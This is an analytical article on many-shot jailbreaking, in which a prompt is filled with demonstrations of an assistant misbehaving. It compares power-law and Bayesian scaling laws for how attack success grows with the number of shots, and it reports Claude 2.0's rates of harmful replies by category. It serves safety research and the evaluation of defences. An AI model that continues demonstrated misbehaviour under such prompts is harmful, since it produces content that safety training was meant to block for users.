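# Power-law and Bayesian scaling laws for many-shot jailbreaking

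## Many-shot jailbreaking and how its success is measured

Many-shot jailbreaking gets around a language model's safety training by filling its prompt with demonstrations of an assistant misbehaving, until the model continues the pattern. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, studied it on models of that time, including Anthropic's Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 (70B). The attack worked better with more demonstrations, and the improvement was regular enough to fit with a simple formula. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, later fitted a different formula, derived from Bayes' theorem. From their fits to large models, both groups concluded roughly that safety training changes where the curve of the attack's success starts but leaves in place the learning from demonstrations that drives it. Whether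 the evidence supports this conclusion depends partly on the formulas and partly on what the two groups measured.

### Basic terms

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a blog post that accompanied the paper, the typical window at the start of 2023 was about 4,000 tokens, the size of a long essay, and a year later some models had windows of 1,000,000 tokens or more. Artificial Analysis, in *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, also lists a window of a million tokens for the model Anthropic released in November 2026.

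A shot is one demonstration in the prompt, made up of a question and an answer, and *n* is the number of shots. Shots are useful because of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task or behaviour from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts). For instance, a model given a list of English words with their French translations will translate the next English word without being told to. Users want this ability, and *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), a Google DeepMind paper, reports significant gains on a wide range of ordinary tasks when the number of examples rises from a few to hundreds or thousands. Anil and colleagues suspect that the jailbreak relies on the same mechanism. If they are right, a defence that simply disabled in-context learning would also make the model much less useful.

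Safety training fine-tunes a model after pretraining, the main phase of training, to teach it to refuse or avoid harmful behaviour. One method, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model to reproduce example replies, in this case refusals and harmless answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own replies, and training makes high-reward replies more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of replies and raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model.

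A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, for how a model's performance changes as some quantity grows. Researchers first used such laws to plan training runs, with model size or the amount of training data as the quantity. In many-shot jailbreaking, the quantity is *n*, the number of shots. Anil and colleagues fitted a power law, in which a measure of the model's resistance falls in proportion to a power of *n*. Arora and colleagues used a Bayesian law, in which each shot counts as evidence for one behaviour over another.

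### Why fit a curve at all

One reason is forecasting. The longest prompts that Anil and colleagues used on openly harmful requests held 205 shots and came to nearly 70,000 tokens, and the rate of harmful replies had not levelled off by then. At about 340 tokens per shot, a million-token window has room for roughly 2,900 shots, some fourteen times as many. A developer would like to predict the rate of harmful replies at such lengths without testing every one. Arora and colleagues similarly want to predict failures under many-shot prompts and work out how much fine-tuning it takes to suppress an unwanted behaviour.

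Fitting a curve also helps diagnose what a defence has changed. Suppose two defences each eliminate harmful replies at eight shots. One shifts the whole curve, so the old failure rate returns at 80 shots, while the other flattens it, so extra shots no longer help the attacker. A test at eight shots gives the same result for both, but a fitted curve distinguishes them because the shift and the flattening affect different parameters. In practice, when Anthropic fine-tuned a model to refuse prompts that looked like many-shot jailbreaks, harmful replies still appeared, but only after more shots.

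### Attack success rate

The more intuitive measure is the attack success rate, the share of sampled replies judged harmful. Anil and colleagues used Claude 2.0 as the judge, prompting it with about a dozen hand-labelled examples. When they checked it against 2,000 human-labelled replies, it was right about 98% of the time. They then counted Claude 2.0's own harmful replies to four categories of request that AI companies' usage policies forbid.

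| Category | 1 shot | 2 shots | 4 shots | 8 shots | 16 shots | 32 shots | 64 shots | 128 shots | 205 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.39% | 0.39% | 0.39% | 1.17% | 5.86% | 18.36% | 36.72% | 51.17% | 72.66% |
| Discrimination | 0.78% | 0.78% | 0.39% | 0.78% | 1.95% | 8.20% | 33.20% | 64.45% | 67.58% |
| Illegal or regulated goods | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.39% | 11.72% | 31.25% | 39.84% | 57.42% |
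| Violent or hateful | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.39% | 0.00% | 3.91% | 13.67% | 28.91% | 39.06% |

These figures describe a model from 2023, so they are not failure rates for current systems, but they still show how the rate changes with the number of shots. In the deception category, it barely rises up to eight shots, then climbs from 5.86% at 16 shots to 36.72% at 64 and 72.66% at 205.

The columns on the left are much less informative than those on the right. Every rate in the table is a multiple of 1/256, which suggests that each cell covers 256 replies and that 0.39% is a single harmful reply. A cell with no harmful replies out of 256 is compatible with a true rate between zero and about 1.2%. Misjudged replies could also explain differences this small, although the run of zeros suggests that the judge rarely mistook a plain refusal for a harmful answer. We can't tell from these counts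 whether a second or fourth shot had any effect on Claude 2.0.

Sampling more replies per request can reveal harmful answers that a single reply misses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several safety-trained models without any jailbreak. When they took one reply per request, choosing the most likely token at each step, Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they drew 10,000 random replies per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. This second percentage is not a success rate in the sense of the table above, but it shows that a measured rate of zero often conceals a small probability of a harmful answer, which a test of ordinary size would miss.

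Success rates from different studies are also hard to compare. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons fail because the studies differ in their requests, in their judge, or in whether one harmful reply out of several attempts counts as a success. In the original paper, for example, part of Anil's team repeated the experiment with separate code on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and used GPT-4 as the judge. They got a success rate of 31% on Claude 2.0 with 128 shots, while the table shows rates between 29% and 64% for the same model and number of shots, depending on the category. These numbers could all be correct, but it would be a mistake to draw a curve through points from both experiments.

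### Negative log-likelihood

The measure behind most of the fitted power laws is the negative log-likelihood, or NLL. To compute it, a researcher takes one particular harmful reply, written in advance, and reads off the probability that the model gives to exactly that text. The NLL is minus the logarithm of this probability, averaged over many prompts:

NLL(n) = E[ −ln P(a\* | q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ, q\*) ]

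Here q₁, a₁ and so on are the questions and answers in the shots, q\* is the final question, a\* is the prepared reply to it, and E is the average over draws of all of these. Lower values mean the reply is more likely.

A model produces text one token at a time, so the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the NLL is the sum of their negative logs. If the model gives the three tokens of a reply probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the whole reply has probability 0.01 and its NLL is 0.69 + 1.61 + 2.30, or about 4.61. If further shots raise the three probabilities to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, the reply has probability 0.2 and the NLL drops to 1.61. A tenfold change in the reply's probability always changes the NLL by 2.30.

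The main advantage of the NLL is that it can show changes in probabilities too small to detect by sampling. Suppose that four extra shots raise the probability of a harmful reply from one in a million to one in ten thousand. With 256 samples, a researcher would almost certainly see no harmful reply in either case, while the NLL would fall from 13.8 to 9.2. Anil and colleagues chose log-probabilities for this reason. The method also takes little compute, since it needs no sampling and no judge, and a single pass over a prompt with many shots also gives the NLL for every smaller number of shots. It does require access to the model's probabilities, which not every company provides, so the team had to leave out Google DeepMind's models.

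### Where the two measures part

In general, an NLL cannot be converted back into a success rate. On a set of harmless questions where the misbehaviour was insulting the user, Claude 2.0 gave insulting replies more than half the time from about eight shots on. Yet the NLL of the prepared insults stayed above 100 over the range of shots that Anil and colleagues plotted, which corresponds to a probability below 10⁻⁴³. Both results are correct because the model was very likely to insult the user but very unlikely to use exactly the prepared words.

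A little algebra makes the relation precise. Write R for the probability that the model's reply to a given prompt is harmful in any wording at all. Since the prepared reply is itself harmful, its probability is R multiplied by the probability of that wording among all harmful replies. Taking logarithms gives

−ln P(a\*) = −ln R − ln P(a\* | the reply is harmful)

Only the first term matters for safety, and for long replies it is tiny next to the second. For a question where R rose from 0.39% to 36.72%, the first term would fall from 5.5 to 1.0, yet the NLLs that Anil and colleagues plotted for their four categories of forbidden request lie roughly between 400 and 560. Averaged over many questions, the first term could fall by more than 4.5, because some questions may start from odds of one in a billion. Even so, the shots could also lower the NLL considerably by teaching the model the style,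 length and phrasing of the prepared answers. An exponent fitted to such a curve therefore reflects both the model's growing tendency to misbehave and its growing skill at imitation.

The problem nearly disappears when the reply is very short. Anil and colleagues also used yes-or-no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy, where there is only one way to word the harmful answer. For a single such question, an NLL of 0.01 means the model gives the harmful answer 99% of the time. Averaging NLL across questions still distorts the success rate somewhat. If the harmful answer has probability 0.9 on one question and 0.001 on another, the average success rate is 45%, but the average NLL is 3.5, which corresponds to a probability of 3%.

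Other researchers are also cautious about NLL. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) mostly use the probability of a specific output because it is quick to compute. They acknowledge that it may not reflect how likely the model is to give useful harmful instructions. Repeated sampling gives a closer estimate but takes far more compute. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) call NLL a proxy and also report the verdicts of two AI judges. They divide NLL by the length of the reply, which Anil's method does not. A reply of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has an NLL of 139 by Anil's method and 0.69 by theirs, so the heights of the curves in the two papers can't be compared directly.

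Arora and colleagues score their fits on raw probabilities, where mistaking 0.4 for 0.5 is an error of 0.1 and mistaking 0.0001 for 0.001 is an error of less than 0.001. In units of NLL, the second error is larger, at 2.30 compared with 0.22 for the first. A formula can therefore do well by one group's standard and poorly by the other's, even with the same model and prompts.

### What the evidence has to decide

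It remains unclear which curve is right and how well the measurements reflect harmful behaviour. A power law and a Bayesian law can both fit the same few dozen measured points but diverge beyond them, so a forecast for thousands of shots depends on which law is used. A good fit to the NLL of long prepared replies is weaker evidence about harmful behaviour than a good fit to yes-or-no answers or to judged samples.

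The second is which parameters safety training changes. If it changes only the curve's starting height, which is the intercept in the power law and the prior in the Bayesian law, then a long enough prompt can undo it, and longer context windows make such a prompt more likely to fit. If training can also slow the rate at which a model learns misbehaviour from its prompt, the protection could hold at lengths nobody has tested. The choice of curve matters here too, because the intercept and the prior are different quantities, and a change that appears only to shift the curve under one formula may not appear that way under the other.

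## The power law and its bounded variants

In Anil and colleagues' measurements, the average NLL of a prepared harmful reply fell with the number of shots along a curve of the form

NLL(n) = C·n^(−α) + F

Here C is the intercept, α the exponent and F the floor, all constants fitted to the measured points. Anil and colleagues write the floor as K, but K has another meaning in the Bayesian law. When the floor is zero, multiplying the number of shots by a fixed factor always divides the NLL by a fixed factor. For example, if α is 0.5, four times as many shots halve the NLL, whether from 1 shot to 4 or from 256 to 1,024.

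The formula has long been used in research on learning curves, which plot a model's performance against the amount of training data. The review *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) reports that studies often find that a power law with an added constant fits well. But in one comparison in the review, of 86 curves that some formula fitted well, a three-parameter exponential had the lowest error in 64 cases and the power law in 13.

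*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) stresses that a curve is a power law only in a particular quantity, which here is the number of shots in a single prompt. Other researchers have instead fitted power laws in the number of repeated attempts at the same request. Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the exponent of those curves drifts as the number of attempts grows.

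### What each constant does

A log-log plot has logarithmic scales on both axes, so equal distances stand for equal ratios. With F = 0, taking logarithms of the formula gives

ln NLL = ln C − α·ln n

This is a straight line with slope −α. Its height at one shot is ln C, because ln 1 is zero. The made-up curves below show the effect of changing one constant at a time.

| Constants | 1 shot | 4 shots | 16 shots | 64 shots | 256 shots | 1,024 shots |
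|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 10, α = 0.5, F = 0 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| C = 20, α = 0.5, F = 0 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| C = 10, α = 0.25, F = 0 | 10 | 7.07 | 5 | 3.54 | 2.5 | 1.77 |
| C = 10, α = 0.5, F = 1 | 11 | 6 | 3.5 | 2.25 | 1.63 | 1.31 |

Doubling C raises the line without changing its slope, so every NLL in the first row appears in the second at four times as many shots. Halving α makes the line less steep but leaves its value at one shot unchanged. By 1,024 shots, the NLL is nearly six times as high as with the original α.

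A positive F bends the line. The slope at any point is −α times the share of the NLL that lies above the floor. In the last row, this share is 10/11 at one shot, so the slope is −0.45. By 1,024 shots, only 0.31 of the 1.31 lies above the floor, and the slope is −0.12. A slope read off a plot therefore equals the exponent only where the floor is negligible.

### The intercept is a one-shot value

As n approaches zero, n^(−α) grows without limit. The formula therefore gives an infinite NLL, or a probability of exactly zero, for a harmful reply to a prompt with no demonstrations (zero-shot). Real models give every reply some nonzero probability, so the formula must fail somewhere below one shot. At one shot, the formula gives C + F. Anil and colleagues describe the intercept as a measure of the zero-shot likelihood, but this is only loosely true, because the zero-shot and one-shot values could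 be far apart if the first demonstration has a large effect on the model.

The intercept also depends on the unit of length. If each shot takes 340 tokens, plotting the NLL against tokens instead of shots multiplies the intercept by 340^α, or about 18 if α is 0.5, but leaves the exponent and the floor unchanged. When two models have different exponents, changing the unit can reverse which has the higher intercept.

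### How many shots an attack needs

Setting the formula equal to a target NLL and solving for n gives, when F = 0,

n = (C / target)^(1/α)

For a single yes-or-no question, a target of 0.69 means that the model gives the harmful answer half the time. With C = 5, the attack needs about 7 shots to reach this target if α is 1, about 52 if α is 0.5 and about 2,700 if α is 0.25. If a defence doubles C to 10, the attack needs about 14, 208 and 43,000 shots respectively, because doubling C multiplies the shots needed by 2^(1/α). Raising the intercept therefore helps much more when in-context learning is slow (low α) than when it is fast.

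Anil and colleagues write that the number of shots needed grows exponentially with the intercept. This holds if the intercept means ln C, the height on the log-log plot. They accept that raising the intercept might be enough to defend a model with a limited context window, but they worry that combining the demonstrations with other jailbreaks can lower it again.

With a positive floor, the formula becomes n = (C / (target − F))^(1/α). The number of shots needed grows without limit as the floor rises towards the target, and once the floor reaches it, no number of shots is enough. For the yes-or-no question, a floor of 4.6 would keep the probability of the harmful answer below 1% at any prompt length. This is why Anil and colleagues conclude that an effective defence should lower the exponent or raise the floor.

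With F = 0, halving α squares the number of shots needed, which is why 52 became 2,700 above, but that number is still finite. Only an exponent of zero or a floor above the target stops the attack at every length. A floor is hard to confirm because it barely affects the data until the NLL comes close to it. For long replies, a high floor may reflect only the exact wording of the prepared reply.

### Where a power law could come from

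Anil and colleagues found similar curves on ordinary tasks unrelated to safety and looked for a simple mechanism that could produce them. Their toy model is a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and updates it layer by layer. Its attention heads carry information between tokens. Each head takes a weighted average of vectors from earlier tokens, with positive weights that sum to one, and adds the result to the current token's vector.

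In the toy model, the early layers gather the information in each shot onto the shot's last token. One attention head in a middle layer then attends equally to these last tokens and writes their average onto a token in the final question. The remaining layers produce the reply, and the shots can influence them only through that average.

Write vᵢ for the vector that the head would output if it attended only to shot i. With n shots, its output is

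hₙ = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

The shots are random draws from a large pool, so hₙ varies around the pool's average, v. By the central limit theorem, the deviation hₙ − v is approximately normal when n is large, and its typical size shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

The next step is to work out what this does to the attack's success. Let f(h) be the probability of success when the head's output is h, for a fixed final question. If h is a single number and σ² is the variance of the vᵢ, a Taylor expansion around v gives

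f(hₙ) ≈ f(v) + f′(v)·(hₙ − v) + ½·f″(v)·(hₙ − v)²

Averaged over random draws of the shots, the middle term vanishes, because the deviations above and below v cancel. The squared deviation doesn't cancel, and its average is σ²/n. So

average success ≈ f(v) + ½·f″(v)·σ²/n

The same argument holds for vectors, with a matrix of second derivatives in place of f″ and a covariance matrix in place of σ². Anil and colleagues' version leaves out the factor of ½, which affects only the size of the constant. The success probability approaches its limit f(v) with an error proportional to 1/n, a power law with exponent −1. If f(v) > 0, the NLL also approaches its floor of −ln f(v) as a power law, with α = 1.

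A numerical example shows how limited this mechanism is. Let f be the logistic function, with v = 2 and σ² = 1. As the number of shots n grows, the success probability approaches 88.1%, with an error of about −4 percentage points divided by n, so a single shot already gives about 84%. Extra shots only reduce the noise in an average that was centred on the right value from the start. With v = −2, f curves the other way and success would fall from about 16% at one shot towards 11.9%, so averaging alone does not guarantee that more demonstrations help the attacker.

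### Attention to the start token

Anil and colleagues also describe another source of the same exponent, and here the extra shots do more work. Prompts usually begin with a special start token. An attention head can't give any token a weight of exactly zero, so the start token always takes some attention away from the shots. Let s be the start token's weight relative to that of one shot. The head's average output is then

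hₙ = [s / (n + s)]·v_start + [n / (n + s)]·v

where v_start is what the head would output if it attended only to the start token. With s = 10, the shots have half of the head's attention at 10 shots and about 91% at 100. The output moves steadily from v_start towards v, and the remaining gap is proportional to s/(n + s), which is close to s/n once n is much larger than s. This deviation always points the same way, so the first-order term of the Taylor expansion no longer cancels, and the success probability again approaches its limit with an error of order 1/n.

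In real models, s might be large. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes heavy attention to the first token as a general tendency of language models, and *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that the first token receives 52% of all attention on a standard set of web text. If a head gave the start token that share in a prompt with 20 shots, s would be about 22, and the shots would have little influence until there were a dozen or more. But the 52% is an average over all heads, and the heads that read demonstrations may behave differently.

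Both mechanisms have some direct evidence inside real models. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, gave language models simple tasks, such as naming the next letter of the alphabet, and examined the internal vector that represents the task. As the number of examples, n, grew, the average vector's distance from its many-example limit shrank roughly as 1/n, as expected from attention to the start token. The variance around the average also shrank roughly as 1/n, as expected from averaging.

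The assumption of equal attention holds up less well. Jiang and colleagues found that corrupting one example did more damage when that example came late in the prompt. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) finds that the contributions of examples add up almost linearly, but with weights that depend on context. Unequal weights matter for the derivation because the noise shrinks as 1/n only if attention stays spread over many shots.

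### The predicted exponent and the measured slopes

Both mechanisms predict an exponent of −1, whatever the model or task. The published slopes differ widely from this and from one another. For long replies to forbidden requests, Anil and colleagues plotted NLLs for Claude 2.0 that stay between about 400 and 560 from 1 to 64 shots, so none of the curves can have an overall slope steeper than about −0.08. Ackerman and Panickssery fitted a slope of −0.013 to insulting replies from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which corresponds to an exponent of a few hundredths at most. For yes-or-no questions, Anil and colleagues' plots cover four powers of ten in NLL and about two in shots, so slopes there could be steeper than −1.

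With a high enough floor, a power law with an exponent of 1 could in principle produce a shallow overall slope, but the curve would have the wrong shape. To fall from 560 at one shot to 400 at 64 with α = 1, the NLL would need a floor of about 397, and 89% of the fall would occur by the eighth shot. A straight line on the log-log plot between the same two points completes only 54% of the fall by then. The first curve would look sharply bent, unlike the steady decline that Anil and colleagues report.

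The attack success rates test the derivation more directly, since it concerns the probability of success. If this probability approaches its limit with an error of order 1/n, each doubling of the number of shots should add half as much as the previous doubling. In the deception category, the success rate against Claude 2.0 rose by 4.7 percentage points from 8 to 16 shots, 12.5 from 16 to 32, 18.4 from 32 to 64, and 14.5 from 64 to 128. It rose another 21.5 points from 128 to 205 shots, whereas a 1/n error would imply a rise of about 5.4, given the previous gain. Each rate is based on 256 replies, so sampling noise is too small to explain the difference.

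A defender of the toy model could argue that the expansion is valid only close to the limit, and that Claude 2.0 had not yet come close. If so, the derivation doesn't explain the curves that Anil and colleagues measured. They present the mechanisms as prototypes and leave testing them to future work.

An exponent of −1 is also weak evidence for any particular mechanism, because quite different assumptions lead to it. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) derives the same exponent for a model that must infer which of many biased coins produced a sequence of tosses. The theory of ordinary training has a similar difficulty. *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) finds that simple models mostly give errors proportional to 1/n, which fall much faster than the errors in most experiments.

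### Curves that level off at both ends

To describe small numbers of shots better, Anil and colleagues also tried a bounded power law:

NLL(n) = C·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + F

The new constant n_c is the number of shots around which the curve begins to fall. When n is much smaller than n_c, the bracket is close to 1 and the NLL stays near C + F, which is now a true zero-shot value. When n is much larger, the 1 hardly matters, and the formula turns into an ordinary power law with intercept C·n_c^α, until the curve levels off at F. Anil and colleagues fitted this formula to a yes-or-no test for psychopathy, using four sizes of an older model family, and found it accurate even at few shots, though they acknowledge that the extra constant might fully explain the better fit.

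Arora and colleagues added another curve with the same property. The ordinary logistic function levels off in both directions, and they used ln n as its input in place of n. For an NLL that falls with more shots, the resulting log-logistic curve is

NLL(n) = C / (1 + (n/n_c)^α) + F

This formula also equals C + F at zero shots and approaches F as the number of shots grows without limit. At n_c it is exactly halfway between these two values, whatever the exponent. It differs from the bounded power law only in that the 1 is outside the power, and the two formulas are identical when α is 1. The table compares them with a plain power law that behaves the same way at many shots, using α = 0.5 and F = 0 throughout.

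| Curve | 0 shots | 1 shot | 16 shots | 64 shots | 256 shots | 1,024 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, C = 40 | infinite | 40 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Bounded, C = 10, n_c = 16 | 10 | 9.70 | 7.07 | 4.47 | 2.43 | 1.24 |
| Log-logistic, C = 10, n_c = 16 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 3.33 | 2 | 1.11 |

From 256 shots on, the bounded curve and the power law are almost impossible to tell apart, although their values at one shot differ by a factor of four. A raised intercept is therefore hard to interpret. If the true curve is bounded, a plain power law fitted to its straight part has an intercept of C·n_c^α, which depends on both the zero-shot NLL (C) and the number of shots at which learning takes hold (n_c). With α = 0.5, a defence that raised n_c from 16 to 64 would double the fitted intercept without making the harmful reply any less likely at zero shots.

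### Whether bounded fits refute the toy model

Arora and colleagues argue that the toy model must be missing the real mechanism. It predicts a power law that levels off only at many shots, but they argue that bounded curves, which level off at both ends, fit real language models better.

The difference in fit is small. Arora and colleagues measure fit by the normalised root mean squared error (NRMSE), the typical error of a fit divided by the mean of the observed values. Averaged over seven released models, it was 0.1675 for the power law, 0.1637 for the bounded power law and 0.1599 for the log-logistic curve, and most differences between the formulas were not statistically significant. Both bounded curves have one more constant to adjust and contain the plain power law as a limiting case, in which n_c shrinks towards zero while C·n_c^α stays fixed, so they should fit the same points at least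 as well whatever the mechanism. Arora and colleagues also fitted only the first 5% of each curve for small models trained on synthetic data and predicted the rest. In that test the plain power law had the lowest error, at 0.062, compared with 0.114 for the bounded power law and 0.081 for the log-logistic curve.

The argument also leaves out attention to the start token. The start token's share of attention, s/(n + s), can be rewritten as (1 + n/s)^(−1), which is a bounded power law with α = 1 and n_c = s. At zero shots the head outputs v_start, so the success probability is finite there. Jiang and colleagues proved a similar result for a simplified one-layer attention model, where the average output is always a mixture of its zero-shot and infinite-shot values. The infinite value at zero shots comes from extending the 1/n approximation beyond its intended range. A curve that levels off at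 few shots is therefore compatible with the toy model. The model's fixed exponent of −1 is much stronger evidence against it.

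## The Bayesian scaling law

Arora and colleagues derived their law from an account of in-context learning in which a model learns many tasks and kinds of text during pretraining, then uses the prompt to infer which one it has been given. On this account, the model has already learned kinds of text in which the assistant misbehaves. Demonstrations of misbehaviour lead it to assign those kinds a higher probability, and it continues the text accordingly.

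### Inferring the task from the prompt

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) expressed this account mathematically in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Their running example is the biography, which typically gives a person's name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model predicts such a document better once it infers that it is reading a biography, so pretraining favours models that make this inference. When a prompt lists several names with their nationalities, the model can infer the same pattern and follow the next name with a nationality.

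In this theory, a hidden "concept" generates each document, and the model predicts by averaging over all concepts, weighting each by its probability given the prompt. After n examples, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one has changed by a factor of e^(n·r). To get r, divide the examples' probability under the wrong concept by their probability under the right one, take the log, and divide by n. If r settles at a negative value, the wrong concept's weight shrinks exponentially with n.

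However, r isn't guaranteed to be negative. A list of separate examples is unlike natural text, since real biographies don't jump from one person's nationality to another person's name. The theorem requires each example to carry more information about the concept than these jumps obscure. It also assumes that the pretraining documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models (random processes that step between unobserved states, each of which emits tokens), that the language model reproduces their distribution exactly, and that the right concept is one of those seen in pretraining. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't cover arbitrary prompts in natural language.

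### Deriving the law

Arora and colleagues simplify the problem by treating each shot as a single symbol. The model knows M tasks. Before any shots, it gives task m a prior weight ρₘ, and these weights sum to one. If D stands for the n shots seen so far, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that task m is under way:

P(task m | D) = ρₘ·P(D | task m) / Σⱼ ρⱼ·P(D | task j)

The first assumption is that the shots are independent given the task, so P(D | task m) is the product of the probabilities of the individual shots under task m.

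The second assumption is that the shots influence the next prediction only through the probabilities of the tasks. The probability of the next example x is then a weighted average:

P(x | D) = Σₘ P(x | task m)·P(task m | D)

The third assumption is that every shot is identical, and that the next example is the same again. Write Pₘ for the probability of this example under task m. The product over n shots becomes Pₘ to the power n, and substituting it into the weighted average gives

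P(n) = Σₘ ρₘ·Pₘ^(n+1) / Σₘ ρₘ·Pₘ^n

The extra power in the numerator is the probability of the next example itself.

Two of these assumptions matter a great deal for jailbreaks. The second rules out learning within a task. If the shots also teach the model the phrasing of the prepared replies, as they may well do when the replies are long, Pₘ rises with n, and the formula has no term for that increase.

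The third is plainly false for real prompts, which contain different questions and answers. Arora and colleagues write Pₘ as an average over examples, but their proof works only because there is one possible example. When the shots vary, the evidence depends on the average of the logs, which differs from the log of the averages. Suppose every shot has probability 0.8 under the demonstrated task, while under the alternative half of the shots have probability 0.09 and half 0.01. The averages are 0.8 and 0.05, and the log of their ratio is 2.77, but the true average evidence per shot is 3.28.

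### Two tasks and an added coefficient

With M tasks, the formula has M² + M constants, because each task needs a probability for the examples of every other task. For five tasks that makes 30. The measured curves can't determine so many, so Arora and colleagues tie some of them together. In the version they use for released models, all the tasks other than the demonstrated one give the demonstrated reply the same probability. Their terms then add up to a single term, and the law has only two tasks, the demonstrated behaviour and its alternative:

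P(n) = [ρ·(P+)^(Kn+1) + (1 − ρ)·(P−)^(Kn+1)] / [ρ·(P+)^(Kn) + (1 − ρ)·(P−)^(Kn)]

P+ is the in-task probability, the chance of a demonstrated reply if the model is following the demonstrated behaviour. P− is the off-task probability, the chance of the same reply if it isn't. The prior ρ is the weight of the demonstrated behaviour before any shots.

Arora and colleagues added the efficiency K, a multiplier on n, by hand rather than deriving it from the theorem. They did so because models read token by token instead of shot by shot, and because shots differ in length and informativeness. Bayes' rule corresponds to K = 1. With K = 0.1, ten shots change the model's posterior only as much as one shot would under Bayes' rule. Statistics has a precedent in the fractional posterior, which Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) used as one of their benchmarks for language models in *Is In-Context Learning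 in Large Language Models Bayesian?* A learner with K far below 1, as in most of the fits to Llama 3.1 8B, still combines prior and evidence in the Bayesian form but heavily discounts the evidence.

### Log odds and the turning point

The law becomes much simpler in terms of odds. Let w be the weight of the demonstrated behaviour after n shots. Dividing its term by the alternative's term and taking logs gives

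ln[w / (1 − w)] = ln[ρ / (1 − ρ)] + n·K·ln(P+/P−)

The log odds start at a value set by the prior and rise by the same amount with every shot. This amount, K·ln(P+/P−), is the evidence per shot. The probability of the demonstrated reply is then

P(n) = w·P+ + (1 − w)·P−

At the turning point, n\*, the two behaviours are equally probable, so the log odds are zero. Writing ρ+ for ρ and ρ− for 1 − ρ, and solving for n, gives

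n\* = ln(ρ−/ρ+) / [K·ln(P+/P−)]

If P+ = 0.8, P− = 0.05 and K = 0.1, the evidence per shot is 0.1 × ln 16, or about 0.277. With a prior of 0.01, the log of the prior odds against the behaviour is 4.60, so the turning point comes at about 17 shots. With a prior of 0.0001, the log odds are 9.21 and the turning point comes at about 33 shots. The table shows the resulting probabilities of the demonstrated reply for these two cases and for a third with a prior of 0.01 and K = 0.05.

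| Constants | 0 shots | 10 shots | 20 shots | 30 shots | 40 shots | 50 shots | n\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.01, K = 0.1 | 5.8% | 15.4% | 59.1% | 78.2% | 79.9% | 80.0% | 17 |
| ρ = 0.0001, K = 0.1 | 5.0% | 5.1% | 6.9% | 26.8% | 70.1% | 79.3% | 33 |
| ρ = 0.01, K = 0.05 | 5.8% | 7.9% | 15.4% | 34.4% | 59.1% | 73.4% | 33 |

Lowering the prior moves the curve to the right without changing its steepness, while halving K stretches the curve. Either change puts the turning point at about 33 shots here, but they provide very different protection as context windows grow. Every tenfold cut in the prior adds only about 8 shots. To push the turning point from 33 shots to 330, a developer would have to lower the prior from 10⁻⁴ to about 10⁻⁴⁰ or cut the evidence per shot by a factor of ten.

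If the evidence per shot is positive and doesn't shrink, a long enough attack can overcome any positive prior, however low. Arora and colleagues' fitting procedure forces P+ to be larger than P−, which they say makes the fits slightly worse but easier to interpret. With a positive K, this constraint makes the fitted weight of the demonstrated behaviour approach 1 as n grows. They observe that this weight saturates even in a safety-trained model, but the saturation at very large n is partly a consequence of the formula. Whether the weight saturates within the range of shots they measured is more informative.

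### Checking the straight line

If P+ is close to 1 and P− close to 0, the log odds of a harmful reply should rise linearly with n. In a rough check using the attack success rates that Anil and colleagues measured on Claude 2.0, the rise was far from linear in the deception category. The log odds rose by about 0.080 per shot between 16 and 32 shots, but by only about 0.011 per shot between 64 and 205.

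One possible reason is that the curve averages over requests with different priors and therefore different turning points. Pooling many steep rises at different places produces a gradual curve, even if every request follows the law exactly, so a fit to the pooled curve would give too low a K. Another possible reason is that later shots add less evidence than earlier ones, as in the variants in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) and *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026). The pooled rates aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, but the difference matters for long prompts. Each request's turning point grows in proportion to the log of the prior odds under the first explanation, and faster under the second.

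### What a curve can and cannot fix

The two-task law is a logistic curve in n, with a lower level P−, an upper level P+, a midpoint n\* and a steepness equal to the evidence per shot. If the measurements cover the whole curve, they determine all four parameters. The log of the prior odds is then minus n\* times the steepness, and K is the steepness divided by ln(P+/P−).

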